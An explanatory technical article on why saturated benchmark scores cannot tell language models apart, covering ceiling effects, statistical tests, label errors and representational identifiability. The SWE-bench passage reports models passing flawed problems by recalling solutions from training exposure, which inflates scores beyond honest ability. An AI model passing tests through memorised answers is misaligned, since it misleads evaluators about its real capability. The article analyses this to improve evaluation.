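# Benchmark ceilings in language-model evaluation: why saturated accuracy and recall cannot tell internal representations apart, and how to build metrics that can

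## Scores, ceilings and internal representations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare language models. Every benchmark has a ceiling, the highest score a model can get on it in practice. When the leading models all score close to the ceiling, the benchmark no longer shows which of them is better. Their similar scores also give little information about whether they reach their answers in the same way, because the scores depend only on what the models output. To tell such models apart, researchers need finer measures, based either on more detail in the outputs than right or wrong or on the numbers a model computes internally on the way to an answer.

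### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match.

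Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference is 42, both 41 and 7,000 score 0. Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly, which under exact match is the average of these scores, so 970 correct answers out of 1,000 give an accuracy of 97%. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used only exact matching, while about a fifth gave partial credit for some answers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a typical benchmark paper gives readers little help in judging whether a one-point gap is more than chance.

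The word "recall" has two uses. In classification, recall is the fraction of actual positives that the classifier finds. A spam filter that catches 15 of the 20 spam messages in an inbox has a recall of 75%. False alarms don't affect recall, so a filter that flags every message as spam has a recall of 100%.

In research on language models, recall more often means returning a particular piece of information. Sometimes the model learned that information in training. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) study this kind of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The model receives a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", and must supply the missing attribute from its parameters. In other tests, the information is in the text the model has just read. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) use lists of keys and values in *Tasklets*,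 a set of small synthetic tests. If the context pairs key 4 with value 7, the model must return 7 when key 4 appears again. In the next context, key 4 may have a different value. Zuhri and colleagues reserve "recall" for such cases and call the retrieval of a mapping learned in training "memorisation", but others use the terms more loosely. In both kinds of test, the score is the share of target items that the model returns, so it cannot exceed 100%.

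### Ceilings, saturation and stagnation

Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call this problem the ceiling effect. Above some level, a test no longer registers differences that exist. For example, if the top bracket in a survey of household income is "$100,000 a year or more", households with incomes of $100,000 and $500,000 tick the same box. If every household in that bracket doubled its income, the survey would show no change, and an analyst might conclude that whatever caused the rise had no effect.

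In classical test theory, the oldest formal account of test scores, a ceiling lowers reliability. Each observed score is the sum of a true score, which is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test, and an error. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. A ceiling compresses the range of true scores among the best test-takers, so most of the remaining spread in their scores is error, and ranking them by those scores is close to ranking them at random.

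*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) includes a small experiment in which a recall score reaches its ceiling. It compares three networks of similar size on sequences that contain 16 cue–target pairs followed by three cues to answer, scored by exact match. The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reached 100%. Mamba, which carries a compressed running state forward instead of looking back at each earlier word, reached 97.8%. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, got 0.5%, which is chance. The test separates the LSTM from the other two, but it can't measure how far the Transformer's recall extends beyond 16 pairs, because a network that can barely manage 16 and one that can manage 200 would both score 100%.

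The ceiling often lies below 100%. If 30 of a test's 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%, and a model that scores 98% has matched some of the errors. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems. OpenAI found that many of the problems that models frequently failed had automatic tests that rejected working solutions.

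Akhtar and colleagues also draw a distinction needed to diagnose a ceiling. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark can register. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the benchmark is stagnated. On the test with 30 faulty answers, five models scoring between 96.1% and 96.9% would indicate saturation, provided that noise could account for the gaps, whereas five scoring between 41% and 42% would indicate stagnation. In the second case, higher scores are still possible, and a new kind of model may break the tie, which may come from a weakness the current models share, from noise or from a flaw in the test.

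Neither definition depends on human performance. Models can score above the human average and still differ measurably from one another. The benchmark then still has discriminating power, which is its ability to separate things that differ, given its measurement noise.

The top scores on a benchmark are often tied. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, using an index that compares the spread of the top five scores with the expected noise. Some of the 29 may be stagnated rather than saturated, because the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling and can be high even when all the scores are low.

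A saturated benchmark can still be a good test. If it is valid and every model passes it, then the models can do the task, although their scores can't show which model is best. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Just over half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. For the rest, near-perfect scores leave it uncertain whether the models have the ability or have only learned to pass the test.

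### From tokens to a chosen word

Tracing how a model produces a single answer helps show what a score leaves out. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in detail; an outline follows.

1. The model's software cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one.
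2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector already there.
3. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix. This yields one number for every token in the vocabulary, called that token's logit. A higher logit means a more likely next token.
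4. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
5. The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes during step 2. The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations computed there, though Ferrando and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. A model has many representations of the same input, one for each layer and position. Even small models have many layers. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, describe everything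 after the last layer as a linear readout, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Because the readout is so simple, nearly all of the computation that distinguishes a good answer from a bad one happens before it, in the representations.

Exact match keeps very little of what a model computes. Suppose two models complete "The capital of France is" and can choose only from the tokens Paris, Lyon and Rome. Model A computes logits of 9, 6 and 5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Model B computes logits of 6.1, 6.0 and 3.0, which become 51.3%, 46.4% and 2.3%. If the software takes the most probable token, both models answer "Paris" and score 1, although a slight disturbance could have made model B answer "Lyon".

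The difference is in the margin, which is the distance of the correct answer from the decision boundary, the point at which the answer would change. For a model's outputs, one common version is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit among the other tokens, which is 3 for model A and 0.1 for model B. Accuracy depends only on the sign of this number. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) defines accuracy in its associative-recall experiments as the fraction of items on which the target's margin over a distractor is positive. At 100% accuracy, every margin is above zero, but the margins may still vary widely.

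Researchers can also measure margins inside a model by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's representations while the model itself stays frozen. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that predicts whether each word is a noun or a verb from one layer of a model trained only to judge the sentiment of a text. The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe with weight vector w and offset b computes w·h + b for a representation h and predicts "noun" if the result is positive. Its margin on that word is the distance of h from the boundary, |w·h + b| / ‖w‖, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the representation, but not that the model uses it.

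### Two questions that a saturated score leaves open

When several models have the same near-perfect score, an evaluator may want to know which would do better on harder items or on longer or noisier inputs, and also whether the models work alike internally. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, likewise distinguishes measures of functional similarity, which compare networks' outputs, from measures of representational similarity, which compare their internal activations.

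Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Models that give the same answers may still differ internally. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examined facts that the models under test had already predicted correctly, so accuracy on those items could not distinguish the models. The study corrupted the part of the input that named the subject, restored the original activations of one component at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Early feed-forward blocks mattered most in a GPT model and a LLaMA model, while early attention blocks mattered most in a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. The evidence for attention is mixed, because a follow-up test that cut off the attention blocks' contribution barely changed the result for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The stronger support came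 from a harsher intervention that blocked the output of whole components. These two models are also not fully independent cases, since the DeepSeek model was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Even so, the difference matters for correcting stored facts by editing the network, because editing the early feed-forward blocks may work in one model and fail in another that answers just as well.

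Internal representations don't reliably predict behaviour either. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved for simple two-layer linear networks that the same function can arise from different hidden representations and that the same representations can support different functions. For example, two language models could compute identical vectors up to the last layer and then apply different readout matrices to them. Comparing their representations at that layer would show no difference, even if one model got every answer wrong.

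## Checking whether a score has reached its ceiling

When several models score nearly the same, it makes sense to find out why before comparing their internals. The cause could be a ceiling, too few test items, faulty reference answers or a weakness the models share. Each needs a different fix, and leaderboard scores don't show which cause applies.

### Signal and noise near the top

If a model has probability p of answering each item correctly, its accuracy on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is how far chance alone typically moves the observed accuracy from p. On a 500-item test, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points when p is 50% and 0.6 points when p is 98%. Scores near the top are less noisy, which might make the best models the easiest to compare.

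Models near the ceiling are harder to compare because the gap between their scores shrinks faster than the noise, even when the difference in ability stays the same. A common measure of ability is the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), whose unit is the logit. (These logits describe a model's chance of getting an item right, whereas those in the previous section were scores for tokens.) A lead of 0.5 logits always multiplies the odds by about 1.65. On average, the stronger model will score 62.2% if the weaker one scores 50%, but only 98.8% if the weaker one scores 98%.

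The table shows the score gap that a lead of 0.5 logits produces on a 500-item test at different starting scores. The standard error of the gap combines the noise in both scores.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
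| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would show a gap that large only 5% of the time. The same lead is clearly significant when models score around 50%, borderline at 90% and indistinguishable from noise at 98%. At 98%, the test would need about 8,100 items for the lead to reach the 3.9 standard errors in the first row.

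At accuracy p on n test items, a small lead of δ logits produces an accuracy gap of about δp(1 − p), with a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). As p approaches 100%, the gap shrinks faster than its standard error, because the gap is proportional to p(1 − p) and the standard error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p).

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks, found that most did not report statistical significance, and advised designers to make sure that a 1% improvement is reliably detectable. If that means detecting a difference of one percentage point four times out of five, then telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000 items per model, while telling 98% from 99% takes about 2,300. But one point is a much larger improvement near the ceiling. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, a gain of 0.70 logits, while one that goes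 from 50% to 51% has gained 0.04. A test near the ceiling can therefore meet the one-point standard and still miss sizeable differences in ability.

Item response theory, a family of psychometric models that treats each item separately, describes the same loss in terms of information. In its two-parameter version, a model of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply P rises with ability. The information an item gives about θ is the squared slope of this curve divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is a²P(1 − P).

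An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model gets it right half the time. With a = 1, an item gives 0.25 units of information at P = 50% and 0.0196 at P = 98%, so about 13 items at 98% give as much information as one at 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, which is the sum over all items. With 500 items, the standard error is 0.09 logits if P = 50% on every item and 0.32 logits if P = 98% on every item.

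These figures assume that all the items are equally hard, which is the best case. Suppose instead that a model never misses 480 of the items and gets the other 20 right half the time. It still scores 98%, but the 480 easy items carry no information, so the total information drops from 9.8 to 5. The benchmark is then effectively a 20-item test for comparing models at this level. Adding items that the best models get right about half the time would help most. Scoring the existing items more finely than right or wrong would also help.

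### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues calculate their saturation index from public leaderboards, using the benchmark's size n and the scores of its five best models, s₁ (the highest) to s₅.

1. The standard error of a score s is SE(s) ≈ √(s(1 − s)/n_eff), where n_eff = n^α is an "effective" test size and α is 0.5 by default.
2. The standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models is SE_Δ ≈ √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).
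3. The normalised range is R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_Δ.
4. The saturation index is S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five models are exactly tied, and it approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues sort the values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

One of their examples is MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In their data, the top five scores run from 99.2% for OpenAI's o3 to 98.2% for Claude Opus 4. The effective test size is √500, or about 22.4. The standard error of the gap between those two scores is √((0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018)/22.4) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points. The normalised range is 0.010/0.034 ≈ 0.30, and the index is exp(−0.30²) ≈ 0.92, which is very high.

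The result depends heavily on α. In sampling theory, the standard error is based on the actual number of items, which corresponds to α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest ones would otherwise get tiny standard errors and very low indices. But with α = 0.5, the formula treats 500 problems as if they were 22. With the same scores and α = 1, the standard error for MATH-500 falls to 0.0072, the normalised range rises to 1.40, and the index drops to 0.14, which moves the benchmark from "very high" to "low".

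The next table shows the same calculation for all five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues present as case studies. The last two columns give the results of their formulas with α = 1.

| Benchmark | Items | Range of top five (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Range in ordinary standard errors | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 1.4 | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.6 | 0.70 (high) |
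| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 2.9 | below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.2 | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | 8.7 | below 0.01 (very low) |

The labels can be misleading under either setting. With α = 0.5, LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated even though its first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart, which most researchers would call a clear difference. With α = 1, MATH-500 counts as having low saturation even though its first and fifth models are only 1.4 standard errors apart, which most would call a tie. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so nearly the whole "low" bin consists of ties when α = 1.

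Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. They add that most of the others moved to a neighbouring bin, although MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each moved three bins. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two settings. The index is therefore reasonable for deciding which benchmarks to check first, but a poor basis for declaring any one of them saturated.

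LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but the leading models score only about 79% on it, so Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a probable case of stagnation.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues drew their sample from 61 technical reports and model cards that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, and from widely cited benchmark papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation and up-to-date leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps in areas such as multilingual testing. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, answer format and other properties. Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 had very high saturation. These saturation counts use α = 0.5.

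Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was high or very high for 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included the other properties. Developers have had longer to optimise for older benchmarks, and the questions have had longer to leak into training data, but the study can't separate these causes.

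The finding that larger benchmarks had lower indices needs more caution. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets partly because of it. More items do improve resolution, as the first table implies, but the number of items is also part of the index's formula. Quadrupling it cuts the standard error by a factor of 1.4 and lowers the index even if no score changes, so the regression partly recovers a relationship built into the index.

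The comparison of public and private benchmarks is the weakest part of the study. Many developers keep test questions secret to stop models from training on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the two groups, and their June 2026 summary of the work lists private test sets among the things that don't prevent saturation. But the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, which is too few to show whether secrecy helps. If secrecy had no effect and half of all private benchmarks became saturated, a sample of four would still contain one or no saturated benchmarks about 31% of the time, so even a result that seemed to show a strong benefit could easily be chance.

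Other comparisons include more cases. The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices and the 31 with open-ended answers were similar in age and saturation. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, which suggests that careful construction helps, though the evidence is observational.

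### Comparing two models on the same items

The calculations so far treat each model's score as if it came from a separate random sample of items, but all the models answer the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. An item that two models both get right or both get wrong gives no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

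Let b be the number of items that only model A gets right, and c the number that only model B gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so b and c should be close. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that on 1,000 items model A gets 900 right and model B gets 880, with this overlap:

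| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 870 | 30 |
| A wrong | 10 | 90 |

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 items. Both miss 90, only B misses another 30, and only A misses another 10. An unpaired test on the 2.0-point gap, which has a standard error of 1.4 points, finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.15). McNemar's test, which uses only the items where one model is right and the other wrong, gives (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10, which is significant (p ≈ 0.002). The paired test is more sensitive here because the models miss so many of the same items. If their errors were unrelated and their accuracies unchanged, both would miss only about 12 items, while B alone would miss 108 and A alone 88. McNemar's statistic would then be 2.04 (p ≈ 0.15), matching the unpaired result. Comparing models with an unpaired test can therefore make a benchmark look saturated when it isn't.

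When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. If there are five disagreements and A wins them all, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the 5% threshold. If there are six and A wins them all, the p-value is 0.031. A lead of five items or fewer in a single run therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level, however long the test is.

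That rule resolves the MATH-500 case without any choice of α. The gap between 99.2% and 98.2% is five problems out of 500, so a single run can't separate the first model from the fifth, whichever problems they missed. (One of the reported scores, 98.3%, is not a whole number of problems, so at least some of the scores were probably averages over several runs. The individual runs might reveal a little more.)

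*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models, each with up to 9 billion parameters, on working out what a user wants from a short request. On 500 requests from the MASSIVE dataset, McNemar's test found no significant difference between any two of the five best models (p-values from 0.14 to 0.34 across the ten pairs). No model scored above 80%, so the tie doesn't look like saturation. It may be stagnation among small models, or the sample may be too small. If two models disagree on 100 of the 500 items, one must lead by about 20 items, or 4 percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

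Ganesh and colleagues call another dataset, SNIPS, saturated because more than half the models (32 of 41) scored above 80% on it. Unlike the criterion used here, theirs would count a test as saturated if scores were spread between 81% and 99%, even though it could still rank many of the models. A better reason to distrust SNIPS is that one older model, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on it but averaged only about 21% across the full set of tests. SNIPS has just seven possible answers, and a high score on it is weak evidence of the broader skill.

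### How label errors lower the ceiling

Two audits from 2026 show how far below 100% the real ceiling can be. The first covers SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and its solution must pass tests that the model never sees.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The reviews found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

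In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details that the description never specified. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for changes that weren't in the description. The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

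The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of the other 418 is flawed, a model that solves every problem as described, but can't guess the hidden requirements, will score about 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, which is 2.7 points below that ceiling and 19.1 points below 100%.

A model can exceed this kind of ceiling if it has seen the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory. Once scores pass the ceiling for honest solutions, a higher score may mean only that a model has had more exposure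 to the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed".

The second audit concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

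If all those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the original version. The true ceiling was probably higher, because some errors may not have affected the scoring. Even so, an evaluator who saw several models tied in the fifties could easily have attributed the tie to the difficulty of the mathematics. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reports that the correction raised all the models' scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged. This would be expected if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score about equally, though a statement from Epoch AI would be better evidence.

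The correction also cut Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, from 50 problems to 43, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 that it keeps private. On 41 problems, a lead must be at least six problems, or almost 15 points, to be significant in a single run. Digital Applied gives the best Tier 4 score in June 2026 as 88%, which leaves about five problems unsolved, so even a model with a perfect score would not have had a significant lead over the best one in a single run.

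### A procedure for diagnosing a tie

The checks work best in this order, because each one rules out an explanation that would confuse the next.

1. Collect the leading models' answers item by item and run McNemar's test on each pair. Five models make ten pairs, so a threshold of 0.005 is safer than 0.05. If the pairs that matter differ significantly, the benchmark can still separate them, and there is no tie to explain.
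2. If they don't differ, work out the smallest lead that the test could have detected. At the 5% level this is about 2√(b + c) items, and never fewer than six. If a smaller difference would still matter in practice, the test is too small and needs more items.
3. If the test is large enough, have experts check the items that the leading models miss. If flawed items account for most of the missing points, the benchmark is mislabelled. Correct or remove those items, rescore the models and start again.
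4. If most of the missed items are sound, compare the top scores with the highest score that a perfect model could get. If they are close, the benchmark is saturated. If they are well below it, the benchmark is stagnated.

Step 4 is the hardest, because the highest possible score isn't always known. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the saturation index to different types of task. All the mathematics benchmarks with high saturation had near-perfect top scores, but nearly all the writing benchmarks had high saturation and top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing tasks have a lower ceiling because the best answer depends partly on the reader's taste. If so, those benchmarks are saturated. But noisy grading or a weakness common to current models would produce the same pattern, and the index can't show which explanation is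 right.

A long plateau doesn't prove that a score has reached its ceiling either. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 records of the best score over time into three groups by shape. In 378, scores rose early and then levelled off, while 241 were closer to a plateau followed by a sudden jump. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a new type of model can end.

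## Why equal scores can hide different representations

Equal scores can't show whether models work alike internally, because very different internal vectors can produce the same score. Picking a token discards some information about the vectors, and averaging over items discards more. Some information can't be recovered even from the model's exact probabilities.

### What picking and averaging discard

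Exact match requires only that the correct token have the highest logit, by any margin. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition as a set of inequalities. If h is the final hidden vector, and token j has output vector wⱼ and offset bⱼ, the model predicts token y when (w_y − wⱼ)·h ≥ bⱼ − b_y for every other token j. Each inequality confines h to one side of a flat boundary, and together they define a region. Every point in that region scores 1, however close it lies to a boundary. When an answer has several tokens, exact match discards the position of h within the region at each step.

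Averaging discards which items the model got right, the information McNemar's test relies on. A score of 97% on 1,000 items means 30 errors, which could be any of about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ sets of items. Item-by-item results restore this information, but they don't show whether a model that failed a recall item never stored the fact or stored it but couldn't retrieve it.

### Different vectors, identical probabilities

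Recording every probability would recover the margins but not the hidden vectors. At the last layer, a token's logit is the dot product h·g of the hidden vector h and the token's output vector g. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every h with Ah and every g with (A⁻¹)ᵀg leaves every logit unchanged: (Ah)·((A⁻¹)ᵀg) = hᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀg = h·g.

For a two-dimensional example, let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that it adds the second coordinate of each hidden vector to the first. Its inverse transpose has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so it subtracts the first coordinate of each output vector from the second. Applying A to model 1's hidden vectors and the inverse transpose to its output vectors gives model 2.

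| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector for "The capital of France is" | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Hidden vector for "The capital of Italy is" | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Output vector for Paris | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Output vector for Lyon | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Output vector for Rome | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Logits for France (Paris, Lyon, Rome) | 6, 3, 0 | 6, 3, 0 |
| Logits for Italy (Paris, Lyon, Rome) | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 6 |

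Both models give Paris a probability of 95.0% for France and Rome 99.5% for Italy, and their outputs would match exactly on any other input too. But the hidden vectors for the two prompts are at right angles and 4.2 apart in model 1, and at 45 degrees and 3.0 apart in model 2. A researcher who used the angle to judge how closely a model associates France with Italy would reach different conclusions about the two models, even though no benchmark could distinguish them.

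In earlier layers, nonlinear functions rule out most such matrices, but some freedom remains. Braun and colleagues list several changes that don't affect the output of a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. These include reordering the neurons, doubling a neuron's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones, replacing a neuron with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight, and adding neurons with no outgoing weight. In a looser test, they adjusted the weights of a trained handwritten-digit classifier until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

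### When similar outputs imply similar representations

At the last layer, changes like the one in the table are the only kind that preserve all the probabilities, if the model meets a fairly mild condition. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models of the form p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where f(x) is the final hidden vector for input x, g(y) is the output vector for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. This class includes language models such as GPT-2 and many image classifiers.

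An earlier result concerns identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internals. Suppose two models have hidden vectors of the same dimension and give identical probabilities for every input. If their hidden and output vectors span all the available dimensions, a single invertible matrix turns one model's hidden vectors into the other's. The inverse transpose of that matrix does the same for the output vectors, measured relative to a reference token. GPT-2 should easily meet the spanning condition, since it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

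Real models never match exactly, and nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations. Researchers usually measure the gap between two models' probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is Σ p(y|x) ln(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)) averaged over inputs and is zero only if the models agree everywhere. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have hidden vectors that no linear map comes close to matching.

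Their construction is easiest to see in two dimensions. The output vectors have equal length and point out from the origin like spokes, and the hidden vectors for each token's inputs cluster near that token's spoke. The second model has the same spokes but assigns them to the tokens in a different order. Each cluster moves with its spoke, so the right token still gets the highest logit. But an invertible linear map of the plane can only keep or reverse the order of directions around the circle, so with four or more spokes, some reorderings cannot be produced by any such map.

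Lengthening the spokes then pushes the probability of the top token towards 100% in both models, and the KL divergence shrinks although the hidden vectors don't change. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates two sets of vectors perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation, never exceeded 0.001.

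This result is relevant to saturated benchmarks because the construction makes both models almost certain of the right answer, as models near the ceiling often are. The tiny probabilities of the wrong tokens distinguish the two arrangements, but they barely affect the KL divergence.

The paper's evidence from trained networks is weaker. Two training runs of an image classifier had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses, much as in the construction. But the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.13, so their outputs weren't close. The example shows that models with similar losses can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical probabilities can.

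Models with close output distributions do have similar representations if the measure of closeness gives enough weight to unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on differences between log-probabilities. They prove that if two models are at most ε apart, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The theorem requires conditions on the labels and inputs used for the comparison, and the bound is loose. With two dimensions, it is informative only if ε is below 0.25, and the two image classifiers were 1.55 apart. With 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.0001.

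A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure. The logit distance d is the root mean square distance between two models' logit vectors, after centring each vector on zero. The mean canonical correlation between the models' hidden vectors is at least 1 − d²/(mμ), where m is the number of hidden dimensions and μ is the smallest variance of the logits along the m directions in which they vary. Models with close logits must therefore have nearly equivalent last layers, unless some direction hardly affects the logits.

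The KL divergence bounds the logit distance d only if every token's probability stays above some minimum τ. Then d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million and the bound is useless in practice.

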